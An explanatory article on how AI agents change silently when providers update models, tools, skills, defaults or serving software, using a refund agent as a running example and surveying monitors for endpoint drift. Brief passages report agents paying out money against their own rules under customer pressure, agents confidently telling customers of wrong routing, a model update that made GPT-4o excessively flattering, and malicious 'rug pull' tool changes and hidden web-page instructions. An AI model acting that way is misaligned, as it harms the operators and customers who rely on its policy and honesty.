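# Silent changes in AI agents when their models, tools or instructions are updated

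## What an agent is built from and how each part can change

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps by calling tools, which are programs that look something up or carry something out. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and process paperwork. The operator of a typical agent owns very little of it. One company hosts the model, another runs the tools, and a third writes the software that connects them. Each updates its part on its own schedule, so the agent's behavior can change even when its operator has changed nothing.

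A change is silent when it takes effect without anyone telling the operator or asking for approval. Some silent changes improve the agent. Others cause a behavioral regression, which means the agent no longer acceptably handles a task that it handled acceptably before the update. Software developers usually guard against silent changes by pinning each dependency. They record its exact version, or a hash of its content (a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes), and refuse anything else. A lockfile lists all the pinned dependencies with their versions and hashes. Several parts of an agent have no version or hash that an operator could record in a lockfile.

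### The parts of a refund agent

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds and rents the agent's model from a provider. The shop's program sends text to an endpoint, which is a web address together with a model name, and gets text back. The name may be an alias, which the provider can switch to a newer model at any time. Or it may be a snapshot name, which often includes a date and should keep referring to one fixed model.

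The harness is the software around the model that builds the prompts, keeps the history and sets the defaults. It works in a loop, sending text to the model, reading the output, carrying out any tool call in it, and adding the result to the text before sending it again. The text starts with the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the operator or the maker of the harness. One of the shop's instructions is "Settle refund requests yourself where the policy allows it."

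The agent has two tools, `get_order` and `issue_refund`. Both come from an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. The company that sells the shop its order software runs the server. The shop found the server in a registry, a catalogue where publishers list servers or skills for others to install.

To learn which tools exist, the harness sends the server a `tools/list` request. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the server must return the tools available at that moment. Each comes with a tool definition, which holds a name, a description in plain language and a schema for the arguments. The definition of `issue_refund` might look like this:

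```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Pay money back for one order. Call get_order first.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {"type": "string"},
      "amount": {"type": "number", "description": "Amount in dollars"}
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount"]
  }
}
```

The last part is a skill, a folder of instructions with a file named SKILL.md and sometimes scripts, which the agent loads for a particular kind of task. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill as a procedure with a condition for when it applies, a condition for when it is finished, and an interface through which the agent can call it. A skill can combine several operations, while a tool performs only one. The shop's skill holds the refund policy, which is to refund damaged goods in full within 30 days of delivery and pass anything above $200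 to a member of staff. The customer service department, not the engineers who run the agent, maintains the skill and publishes it in the shop's internal registry.

### One request from start to finish

A customer writes that the kettle from order A173 arrived cracked and asks for the money back.

1. The harness joins the system prompt, the two tool definitions, the skill's name and one-line description, and the customer's message into one text, and sends it to the endpoint.
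2. The model outputs a request to open the refund skill. Only the one-line description could have prompted this, since the policy itself is not yet in the text. The harness adds SKILL.md.
3. The model outputs a call to `get_order` with the order number. The server returns a record: one kettle, $45, delivered nine days ago. The harness adds the record.
4. The model outputs a call to `issue_refund` for 45. The harness checks the call against the schema and passes it on, and the server pays.
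5. The model writes the reply to the customer.

Each of these outputs depends on all the text so far, so changing a sentence in any part can change the next action. If the skill's one-line description is shortened from "Refunds, returns and damaged goods" to "Returns", the model may never open the policy. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) makes the general point that the description determines whether an agent finds the right skill. Changing "delivery" to "purchase" in SKILL.md may put the same kettle outside the 30 days. A new system prompt with the line "When in doubt, hand over to a colleague" leaves the customer waiting for a human. If "Call get_order first" disappears from the tool description, the agent may pay whatever amount the customer names.

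### How much a sentence can do

The wording of a policy can greatly affect how often an agent succeeds. In *PolicyBank*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested retail and airline service agents on tasks where the written policy diverged from what the business wanted. For example, one retail rule allowed exchanges only for a different version of the same product, and did not mention that a customer with a broken item could get an identical replacement. On the affected airline tasks, Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 1% of the time with the original policy and 90% of the time when a precise sentence was added to clarify each gap. The researchers found these gaps by looking for tasks that four leading models consistently failed, so a typical clarification would probably have a smaller effect.

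Removing a sentence can also do damage. *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) tested customer-support agents that seven AI models had each built from a company's documents. The test deleted the clause that named the team responsible for a certain kind of request, so the correct response was to leave the team field alone or pass the ticket to a human. The agents from six of the models failed every affected ticket. They sent the requests to a team that appeared only in a retired note, and assured the customers of it. Including a rule in a skill makes an action more or less likely but does not guarantee it. In the same study, when ineligible customers pressed politely, roughly nine in ten agents paid out money that was not owed, even where the agent contained the rule against it.

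Editing a tool's description had a large effect in one study and a small one in another. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models two identical tools and added a sentence to one tool's description, calling it the most effective function for the purpose and asking for its use whenever possible. GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, then used that tool over seven times as often as the other. Order also mattered. When the descriptions were identical, the tool listed first got 80% correct use and the second 14%. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, however, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) found that stale examples and marketing language in descriptions lowered the accuracy of the small model Qwen3.5-9B by only about one point. Renaming and reordering parameters lowered it by less than one point, while adding a similar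 tool next to the right one lowered it by almost five.

The two studies' designs explain most of the gap between their results. Chattopadhyay and colleagues edited descriptions in tasks that offered only one tool, so the model had no alternative to choose, and their edits did not promote one tool over another. The refund agent's two tools do different jobs, so rewording a description probably matters little today. It would matter more if the server also offered `issue_store_credit`.

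The harness also affects an agent's behavior because it determines how tools are presented to the model. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (2026) compared models given the same capabilities through MCP and as typed commands. Qwen3-14B scored 20.1 with MCP and 56.7 with commands on a test of household tasks in a text world, but 64.4 with MCP and 59.5 with commands on a shopping test. A harness update that improves performance on one task may therefore reduce it on another.

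### Valid calls with the wrong effect

When an ordinary program's dependency changes in an incompatible way, the failure is usually visible because the code does not compile or a call returns an error. A schema check on an agent's tool calls offers some of the same protection. In the tests by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, most failures were visible in this way, with a missing tool name or missing arguments. A validator could detect 20 of the 22 failures caused by altered interfaces on one benchmark and all 45 on the other.

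Those tests kept each tool's meaning fixed. A harder case is a tool whose meaning changes while its form stays the same. Suppose the order software firm starts to read `amount` in cents. A call with 45 still satisfies the schema and the server still reports success, but the customer receives 45 cents. Updating the tool's description does not fully solve the problem. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) changed the units of tool arguments and documented the change in the description. Models chose the right tool and formed valid calls, but they struggled to compute the converted values even with the paper's corrective method.

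The program behind a tool can also change while the tool's definition stays the same. A server's owner can rewrite the code without notifying the harness (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025, *ETDI*). The protocol's release of July 28, 2026 removed sessions, so any request can now reach any copy of the server (Model Context Protocol, 2026). While the vendor rolls out a new version, `get_order` could therefore run on old code and `issue_refund`, seconds later, on new code.

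Data can also become wrong without causing an error. If the delivery date field in the order record starts to hold the dispatch date, the record still looks plausible. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) cites experiments by Kraishan in which agents flagged plausible wrong values from tools far less often than explicit errors.

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) observe in *Test Before You Deploy* that model providers change weights, safety policies and serving infrastructure behind an unchanged endpoint, and publish no specification of the model's behavior that customers could test against. The release checks software teams normally run compare a new version with a specification, so customers have to write one for the model themselves.

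### Why identical requests get different outputs

A model can return different outputs for the same input, for two separate reasons. If it always returned the same output, an exact comparison of old and new outputs would catch many silent changes.

The first is intended. A model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each candidate token *i* it computes a score *z*, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

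pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

*T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how evenly the probability spreads. The software then draws a token at random using these probabilities. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) describe an invented refund agent with four possible next steps: look up the order (score 2.5), escalate (1.35), ask a question (1.0) or refuse (−1.0). At a temperature of 1, the chances are 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%, so more than a third of identical requests would start with something other than the lookup. At 0.5, the chance of a lookup rises to 87%. In a chatbot, a different token often changes only the wording, but in an agent it can lead to a different tool call, which changes everything that follows.

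The second source of variation remains even when the temperature is set to zero. Many people expect that setting to give repeatable output, because it makes the software always take the top-scoring token. But computers round the results of decimal arithmetic, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c) in the last digit. Providers process customers' requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order of the additions. Willison (2025) quotes the company Thinking Machines Lab, which identified the changing load on servers, and hence the changing batch size, as the primary reason for differing outputs. A difference in the last digit usually has no effect, but it can swap two tokens that nearly tie for first place. According to *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), caching can have a similar effect, because a server that reuses stored work for the opening of a prompt computes fewer tokens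 in one pass, which changes the arithmetic even for a request processed alone.

The scores themselves visibly wander. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) shows the values that GPT-4.1 returned for the one-letter prompt "x" fluctuating over two weeks. At the level of whole outputs, *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that gpt-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, gave different outputs about a quarter of the time at temperature zero. Much of that is presumably harmless rewording. The results of Choi and colleagues say more about actions. At temperature zero, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 87% of the standard retail tasks on a single attempt, but only 75% when all four of four attempts had to succeed. Perfectly repeatable runs would give two equal figures. (A language model also played the customer, so some of the variation may have come from that side.)

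One odd refund doesn't prove that the shop's agent has changed, and ordinary variation can make a real change hard to see. Chishti and colleagues had a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 that passed all their tests one day and failed one the next. They took this as a possible sign of a silent infrastructure change, but with only three to five runs per prompt, chance explains it about as well. They acknowledge that normal randomness is hard to distinguish from an update. A regression suite, the fixed set of tasks and checks that an operator runs on the old and new versions, therefore has to compare success rates over repeated runs.

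### Who can change what

*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) lists four sources of drift in agents: model versions, tool schemas, protocols such as MCP, and packages of skills. It leaves out three parts that are easy to forget: default settings, the provider's serving software, and the data that tools return. If the shop's program doesn't set a temperature, for example, the provider or the harness fills one in. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1 would cut the share of runs that begin with the lookup from 87% to 64%. *Same Request, Different Answer* cites a study in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the serving software differed.

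The table sets out the position for the refund agent. Practice varies between providers and registries, so another operator's entries would differ in places.

| Dependency | Who can change it | Notice to the shop | Can the shop name a version? | Can the shop restore the old one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, by alias | Provider | Sometimes, in release notes | No | Only if a snapshot of the old model is still on offer |
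| Model, by snapshot | Provider, by withdrawing it | Usually a deprecation notice, which says that the model will go | Yes | Until retirement, the day it stops answering |
| Serving software and hardware | Provider | Rarely | No | No |
| Default settings | Provider or maker of the harness | Sometimes, in a changelog | No, but the shop can state its own values | Yes, while the setting remains available |
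| Harness | Its maker | Usually a changelog | Yes | Yes, if automatic updates are off and the old package still works |
| System prompt | The shop; the maker of the harness for any part it adds | Only for the shop's own text | Yes, for the shop's own text | Yes, for the shop's own text |
| Tool definitions | Order software firm | Optional message to the harness | No version field; the shop can store a hash | Not on the firm's server |
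| Code behind the tools | Order software firm | None required | No | No |
| Refund skill | Customer service department | Depends on the registry | Yes, by version or hash | Yes, from a saved copy |
| Data returned by tools | Anyone who can write to the order system | None | No | No; the shop can record old results and replay them in tests |

Some providers offer partial help with changes to the serving software. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns that identical requests can produce different outputs and provides a field, `system_fingerprint`, for tracking changes. The shop can use this field to detect that something changed, but not to request the earlier state.

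The optional message in the row on tool definitions is a notice that a server's list of tools has changed. Under the Model Context Protocol, a server that supports these notices should send them, but only to programs that have subscribed. Without a notice, the harness fetches the list again when its stored copy expires, which happens after five minutes in the example in Model Context Protocol (2026). Either way, the harness receives the new definitions and can put them in the next prompt without anyone at the shop learning of the change.

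### Announced, deliberate, malicious

A change can be announced or unannounced, deliberate or accidental, and well-meant or malicious. These distinctions are independent, though people often confuse them. The switch from dollars to cents would be deliberate and well-meant but would still ruin a day of refunds. It would also count as announced if the firm had mentioned it in an email. Chishti and colleagues describe three accidental faults that degraded Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025 with no change to the interface, including routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests. Anthropic attributed the decline of its coding agent, Claude Code, in the spring of 2026 to two deliberate changes and one bug. A rug pull is a malicious change to a tool after its approval, and the attacker can announce it as a routine improvement.

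Each answer affects how well a different safeguard works. Reading release notes helps only with announced changes. Complaining to the provider may get an accidental change reversed, but a deliberate change in safety policy will probably stay. A digital signature on a tool definition, which Bhatt and colleagues propose, makes the definition much harder to forge. It would not stop the order software firm's own switch to cents unless the shop also reviewed each new version.

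## Fixing the model version, and what a fixed name leaves open

The refund agent requests its model by name, so the shop must choose between an alias and a snapshot. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all recommend specific versions for production use, which is sound advice for an agent that pays out money. But some names that look fixed can later point to a different model, and even when the name is fixed, other things that affect the output can change.

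### Telling an alias from a snapshot

A date in a model's name used to show that the version was fixed. Anthropic's `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` is a snapshot, and the shorter `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version. In 2025 Anthropic typically moved its aliases within a week of a new release. The company dropped the date with the 4.6 generation, so `claude-sonnet-4-6` looks like an alias but is a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* describes the belief that such names are aliases as a common misconception.

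OpenAI's model names are no easier to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the documentation page for its most capable autumn model, lists only one snapshot, the undated `gpt-6-astra`. The similar-looking `gpt-5.6`, however, is an alias for `gpt-5.6-sol`. OpenAI also calls `chat-latest` a snapshot, although that name follows the current model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists four updates to `chat-latest` between June 24 and November 24, 2026.

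Google sorts its model names into stable, preview, latest and experimental. Google says it swaps the model behind a "latest" name with every new release, after two weeks' notice by email. The replacement may be an unfinished model. `gemini-flash-latest` moved to a preview model in January 2026 and to the stable Gemini 3.5 Flash in May.

Companies that resell models add their own naming choices. Google Cloud offers "auto-updated" aliases, which switch to each new stable Gemini version when it comes out. Amazon's Bedrock service adds a prefix to Anthropic's names, as in `anthropic.claude-opus-4-8`. The prefix shouldn't affect the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, since Anthropic said in 2025 that snapshots with the same date were identical across all platforms.

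### What the companies undertake to keep fixed

OpenAI offers snapshots "so that performance and behavior remain consistent". Taken literally, this is the broadest of the three commitments, because it covers the result and not just a component. It is also the hardest to hold OpenAI to, because the company doesn't name the parts that stay the same. OpenAI's *API Overview* adds that outputs vary by nature and tells customers to run their own evaluations as well as pin a snapshot.

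Anthropic commits to less, but more precisely. It "does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID", but it may change the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model. If a previously stable model starts to behave differently, Anthropic says an infrastructure update is the most likely cause. Google uses the weakest wording, saying that stable models "usually don't change".

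| Part | OpenAI snapshot | Anthropic model ID | Google stable name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | "a specific version of the model" | Fixed | "usually" fixed |
| Serving software | No specific commitment | May change | No specific commitment |
| Safety filters | No specific commitment | May change | No specific commitment |
| Default settings | No specific commitment | "Configuration" fixed, sampling logic may change | No specific commitment |

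The row on default settings matters more than it did a year ago because operators can no longer always protect an agent from a changed default by stating a temperature in every request. GPT-6 Astra does not accept a custom temperature, and Google deprecated the setting in July 2026. The harness has defaults too. On October 30, 2026, OpenAI changed one in its Agents API, a service in which OpenAI runs the harness. The harness now shortens old conversation history in the background unless the operator switches this off, and OpenAI warns that the shortening may use more tokens.

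A provider can also change a model's behavior under a fixed name by repairing a bug. OpenAI released `gpt-6-sol` and `gpt-6-luna` on September 22, 2026, and three days later, without changing their names, fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded how both models interpreted images. If the refund agent judged photographs of broken kettles, its decisions could have shifted that day. OpenAI announced the fix and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations, so the change was not silent for anyone who reads the changelog. Customers could not decline the fix, though few would have wanted to.

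### Names that lead to another model

Google has gone further and put different models behind names that customers had reason to think were fixed. In the best-known case, which Google's changelog confirms, the company released `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25`, a paid preview with a date in its name, on April 4, 2025. On May 6 it released a successor, `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06`, and announced that the older name would automatically point to the new model. The news site 9to5Google reported that customers needed to take "no action" to use the improved version. On June 26 Google redirected both dated names to `gemini-2.5-pro`. It scheduled the shutdown of the March name for December 2, almost seven months after that name had stopped pointing to the March model.

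One paying customer noticed the June redirect from the answers alone. In the forum thread *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, the customer complained that style, detail and correctness had declined, and that the output now resembled that of the production version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. A reply confirmed that the old name now pointed to the production version. Google had announced the redirect three weeks earlier, but evidently not everyone who depended on the old model had seen the notice.

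These were previews, and Google's rules for previews are loose. But on October 8, 2026, Google did the same with stable names. Requests for `gemini-3.7-flash`, then eight weeks old, now go to `gemini-3.8-flash`, and requests for `gemini-3.5-flash` go to `gemini-3.6-flash`. In its naming rules that July, Google had used `gemini-3.5-flash` as its example of a stable name. The changelog has no earlier warning of either redirect, though Google may have emailed customers.

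Other companies let the request fail. The cloud company DigitalOcean returns the error "404 Model not found" for models it has withdrawn, according to its *Model Support Policy*. Google Cloud also warns customers of errors when Gemini models reach their retirement dates, so Google's two services don't always treat an old name alike. Google's announcements can be misleading about whether requests will fail. In February 2026, Google said it would shut down `gemini-3-pro-preview` on March 9, but that day requests using the old name got answers from `gemini-3.1-pro-preview` instead of an error.

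A redirect avoids an outage, which matters a lot to a company with a chatbot on its front page. For the refund agent, an error is safer because refunds stop and an engineer finds out within minutes, whereas a redirect would let an untested model issue refunds.

### When a safety filter changes who answers

A provider can also switch models for a single request. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with safety classifiers, programs that check each request and can block it in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. A weaker model, at first Claude Opus 4.8, could then answer instead of Fable 5. How much the caller learns about the switch depends on the product.

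In Anthropic's apps the switch is automatic. According to Anthropic's support pages, the user sees a notice, the answer carries the name of the model that wrote it, and the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Programs that call the model directly get no substitute unless their developers set one up. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* tells developers to prepare for refusals, fallback options and new billing rules. A refusal appears in the response's `stop_reason` field. The vendor WaveSpeed describes an opt-in parameter, `fallbacks`, in which the developer lists other models for Anthropic to try after a refusal. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) shows how to do the same from the developer's own program.

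So Anthropic told callers what had happened for most blocked requests, with one serious exception. Fable 5 also launched with safeguards that altered some answers without notice, as WinBuzzer (2026) reported, and Anthropic apologized for them within days. WinBuzzer describes the target as distillation, the use of one model's answers to train another. *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* includes a post from Anthropic's developer account that describes it as "frontier LLM development". Either way, affected callers had asked for Fable 5, got something deliberately different, and had no field to check. Anthropic then promised a visible fallback every time. The drawbacks, according to WinBuzzer, are that people can probe visible safeguards more easily and that there may be more false alarms while the classifiers improve.

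Anthropic's checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so content the user didn't type can trigger a block. If a customer returning pool chemicals attaches the safety data sheet, for example, the sheet could in principle trigger one. WaveSpeed warns that the refusals continue if the harness leaves the refused turn in the conversation. A badly built agent loop could then keep retrying a refund that will never go through.

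The filters also keep changing. Anthropic wrote in July that it had been adjusting Fable 5's safeguards since launch. By August, the fallback for sensitive biology requests was Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, according to an Anthropic post about improving those safeguards. These changes are consistent with the company's promise about model IDs, which doesn't cover safety classifiers. The same request to the same model name could therefore succeed one month and fail the next.

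OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that aliases for the company's specialist security models can change which model they lead to, and that the model also depends on the customer's approved access. Two companies could therefore send the same name on the same day and reach different models.

OpenAI's coding product Codex has separate safeguards, and one subscriber reported a model substitution in *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the forum Hacker News. The subscriber had asked for GPT-5.3-Codex, noticed that it had become slower and felt different, and switched on detailed logging. The model name in the response was `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11`. One user's log is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it suggests that the harness should record the model name in each response next to the name it requested, and raise an alarm when the two don't match. This check is easy to add, but it would miss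 a change that leaves the reported name alone, such as Fable 5's invisible safeguards.

### One open model on several hosts

Anyone can download an open-weight model, and many companies rent out access to the same one. Its behavior may vary between hosts because they differ in how they store and run the weights.

Hosts save money mainly through quantization, which stores each weight less precisely. A model with 14 billion weights takes up 28 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 14 gigabytes at 8 bits, so the host needs less memory, which is expensive. If the 8-bit version can only represent steps of 1/128, a weight of 0.7312 is rounded to 0.7344. Each rounding error is tiny, but billions of them affect the scores from which the model picks its next token. When two tokens score almost equally, the errors may change which one the model picks, and therefore which tool call an agent makes next.

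*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) raises the possibility that providers quietly switch to quantized versions of a model under an unchanged name to cut costs. As proof that hidden changes occur, it cites other kinds of incidents: routing errors at Anthropic in 2025, and three episodes that year in which bad updates or rogue employees altered the system prompt of the chatbot Grok and changed its behavior on X.

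*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives firmer evidence that hosts differ. Its method regularly samples answers to a fixed set of prompts and tests whether their distribution has shifted. The researchers first tried it on models they ran themselves. Replacing the serving software, or reducing a 14-billion-weight model's precision from 16 to 8 bits, produced a detectable shift at the next check. They then monitored several hosts of the open model Kimi-K2. In November 2025 the method detected no change at the endpoint of Moonshot, the model's developer, but it flagged a change in nearly every new sample from the host DeepInfra. In December it flagged a change at another host, Parasail, whose team confirmed that it had moved to a different hardware provider after a machine failed.

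That confirmation is the most persuasive part, because it ties a statistical alarm to a physical event. The DeepInfra result is harder to interpret. Leshin and colleagues acknowledge that a host that spreads requests over mixed machines may always look unstable, even if it updates nothing. A shift in wording also doesn't necessarily mean worse work, and the paper doesn't test whether agents fail more tasks on the less stable hosts. Three of the paper's four authors belong to Project VAIL, which runs the monitor. It would be sensible for the shop to test the agent on the host that will serve it, and to test again before moving to another.

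*The Silent Versioning Problem in AI Inference* (Skelton, 2026), an article for DigitalOcean, proposes that hosts publish a version string identifying the model, the precision of its weights, the serving software, the type of processor, the template that formats messages for the model, and the safety layer. A name like `claude-opus-4-8` identifies only the model.

### Running the model oneself

An operator who wants to fix all those parts can download open weights and run them. The operator can then store a hash of the weights file, choose the precision, pin the serving software like any other package, and keep that setup indefinitely. No provider could point the model's name to a different model or put a new filter in front of it.

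Skelton calls this the cleanest arrangement for reproducibility, but says most teams avoid it because they would have to take on all the work of running the model. If each refund uses 20,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens over its several model calls, it costs 5 cents at OpenAI's September 2026 list price for GPT-6 Sol, which is $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. A thousand refunds a day cost $50. To match that, a rented machine running around the clock would have to cost about $2 an hour, before the shop pays anyone to look after it. Running the model is more likely to make financial sense for a company that has a hundred times the volume or already employs people to run such machines.

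| Option | Cost | What the operator can fix | What can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alias | Price per token | Nothing about the model | Everything behind the name |
| Snapshot from the developer | Price per token, plus a migration at each retirement | The weights, as far as the promise goes | Serving software, filters, availability |
| Open model on a shared host | Price per token, plus tests of each host | Usually the model's name | Precision, serving software, hardware, message template |
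| Open weights on rented machines | Machine time, even when idle, and engineers | Weights, precision, serving software, template | Hardware, if the landlord replaces it |
| Open weights on own machines | Purchase, power and engineers | All of these | The operator's own upgrades and repairs |

Even the last option doesn't make outputs repeatable, because the batch size still varies with load. The shop also has to patch security holes in the serving software, which the provider used to do, and each patch is itself an update that needs testing. The shop can run only models whose developers publish the weights, which excludes Claude and GPT-6. However, OpenAI's *Deprecations* says that some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its general shutdown.

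### Freezing or following updates

Almost every pinned model version is eventually retired, so an operator who pins one is mostly choosing when to change models. That choice is valuable because new models are not better at everything. In 2023, OpenAI acknowledged that although most of its measurements had improved, "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse", and said it let customers pin versions for that reason. A customer quotes the passage in the forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*.

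Google's customers had the same argument with the company in June 2025. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 05-06 deprecation notice* (2025) recommended the newest preview for "improvements across the board on key benchmarks". One team replied in the same thread that it had tested the newer version on reasoning, comprehension and writing and found it significantly worse, but gave no figures. Both sides could easily be right, since a model can improve on a benchmark's average over many tasks while getting worse at the few that a customer uses it for.

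Pinning a version only partly freezes an agent's behavior. Filters and serving software change under a pinned name, and Google redirected a stable name after eight weeks, so a pinned agent still needs testing. Pinning is still worthwhile because a different set of weights will usually alter an agent's behavior far more than a new request router. Anthropic describes the effects of its infrastructure updates as minor, though the faults of 2025 show that they aren't always.

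The best reason to follow updates is to get repairs. A pinned customer still receives new safety filters and fixes like the one for image encoding, but not repairs to the weights, because Anthropic, for instance, releases changed weights only under a new ID. If a newer model is better at ignoring instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page, the shop gets that protection only by switching to it. But customers who follow updates automatically also get new faults. Skelton recalls that an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering and agreeable before the company corrected it. Programs that used the plain name `gpt-4o` received both the fault and the correction without any change to their code. A fault like that would cost the shop money if its agent decided on refunds.

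The longer a customer stays on one model version, the larger the eventual change also tends to be. OpenAI scheduled `gpt-4-0613`, a model from June 2023, for shutdown on October 23, 2026, and recommended `gpt-5.6-sol` as the substitute. A customer who kept the old model until then would cross more than three years of development in one step. The programming interface can change too. A customer who switches to GPT-6 Astra loses the temperature setting and has to make tool calls through OpenAI's newer Responses API, so if the agent then misbehaves, the cause could be the new model, the lost setting or the different API.

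However, following every release is not obviously less work. An operator on `chat-latest` would have had four new models to test in five months. Without those tests, customers would have found the regressions. The better way to handle large jumps is to keep the production agent on a snapshot, run the regression suite on each major release while the old model is still available, and move when the results justify it. The operator then pays for some extra test runs but rarely has to migrate in a hurry.

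That policy suits the refund agent and others that spend money, change records or act without a human check. An assistant that drafts emails for a person to read can reasonably run on an alias, because the reader catches most bad drafts and a week of worse ones does little harm. Agents that read untrusted web pages or messages fall in between. They need a pinned version, but only for a short time, because attackers keep improving while the model stays the same. Researchers who compare results over months have the strictest needs. They were among those who objected to Fable 5's invisible safeguards, which could have distorted their evaluations without their noticing. For them, running open weights on machines they control is often worth the trouble.

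## Detecting an unannounced change behind a model endpoint

A pinned agent can still change when its provider alters the serving software, the filters or the hardware, so the shop needs a way to notice. Customer complaints arrive late. Chauvin and colleagues note that the serving faults that degraded Claude's answers in 2025 went undetected for weeks. The shop can instead send the endpoint a few test prompts every hour or day and compare the outputs with earlier ones. Identical requests get different outputs even from an unchanged model, so the comparison has to be statistical.

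Since 2024, researchers have published several monitors that detect unannounced changes behind a model endpoint. The cheapest costs less than a dollar a year to run. The monitors have found changes at many hosts of open-weight models, but they are much weaker at showing what changed or whether an agent performs worse afterwards.

### OpenAI's own change marker

A change in OpenAI's `system_fingerprint` field doesn't reliably show that the system behind the endpoint has changed, so detecting a change still requires statistics. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 readings of the field between March 11 and May 10, 2026. They sent the same prompt 100 times in a row from one account, with the temperature at zero and every other setting fixed, and repeated this for six model names. Each of the four dated snapshots returned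 between 37 and 163 different values. The most common value made up no more than 19% of the readings for any model name.

An alarm on every new value would therefore go off constantly. The readings show that requests land on many different serving configurations, but not whether the answers differed. OpenAI has also marked the field as deprecated and left it out of the Responses API, which an agent on GPT-6 Astra needs for its tool calls.

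### Two samples, one question

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) stated the problem in the form that later papers use. P is the distribution of the endpoint's outputs at an earlier date, and Q is the distribution today. The tester collects a sample from each and measures how far apart the samples are. The p-value is the probability of getting a distance at least that large if P and Q are identical. If it falls below a chosen level, often 5%, the tester concludes that the endpoint has changed.

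Suppose the shop asks the model 100 times to name a kitchen appliance. Last month it answered "kettle" 60 times, and today it does so 45 times. An unchanged model would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time, so this is fair evidence of a change. If the shop had asked only ten times in each test and got "kettle" six times last month and four times today, it could not conclude anything.

A test can raise a false alarm or miss a real change. Its power is the probability that it detects a real change. Collecting more samples lowers both error rates but costs more. Most of the progress since 2024 has come from getting more information out of each request.

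The earlier sample can instead come from open weights run on the tester's own machine. The same calculation then shows whether a host serves the model as published.

### Comparing whole responses

Model Equality Testing compares complete answers to ordinary prompts. In its main setup, the tester uses 25 prompts, each with a snippet of Wikipedia text for the model to continue. For each prompt, the tester collects an average of ten continuations, of up to 50 tokens each, from each side of the comparison.

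1. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, count the positions at which both have the same token.
2. Average these counts within the old sample, within the new sample, and between the two.
3. Compute the distance: the average within the old sample, plus the average within the new one, minus twice the average between them.
4. Mix all the answers together, split them at random into two groups, and compute the distance again. After many such splits, the share with a distance at least as large as the real one is the p-value.

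If two old answers match at 12 positions on average, two new answers at 14, and an old and a new answer at 10, the distance is 12 + 14 − 2 × 10 = 6. If the model had not changed, the three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero. Statisticians call this distance the maximum mean discrepancy.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on five open models that they had quantized or watermarked (given a hidden statistical pattern in their text). At a 5% false-alarm rate, the median detection rate was 77.4%. The method was much weaker at telling 32-bit from 16-bit weights. For most swaps to an entirely different model, it detected the change every time, but it detected swaps between related Llama models only about three times in four.

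A later evaluation, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), was less favorable. It reports that the method's power to detect quantization of a smaller model was below 20% and usually close to 5%, about the same as a test that raises alarms at random 5% of the time. The paper also found large distances between copies of the same model on different serving software, and concluded that the method can't be fully trusted. That is a fair objection for someone trying to prove that a host has swapped the model, but the shop also wants to know about new serving software, so it would find such an alarm useful.

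### Reading the probabilities of one token

Some endpoints return the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely candidates for each token they generate. A log probability is the natural logarithm of a token's probability at a temperature of 1, so a token with a 50% chance has a log probability of −0.69. Log probabilities directly show how likely a token such as "kettle" was, which is hard to estimate from a single answer.

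*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, published in December 2025, builds a monitor on this. The program sends the one-letter prompt "x", requests one token of output and stores the list of log probabilities. It repeats this N times at each of two dates. If a token is missing from one of the lists, the program fills in the lowest value on that list. It then averages each token's log probabilities for each date and computes

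S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ⁽¹⁾ − āᵢ⁽²⁾|

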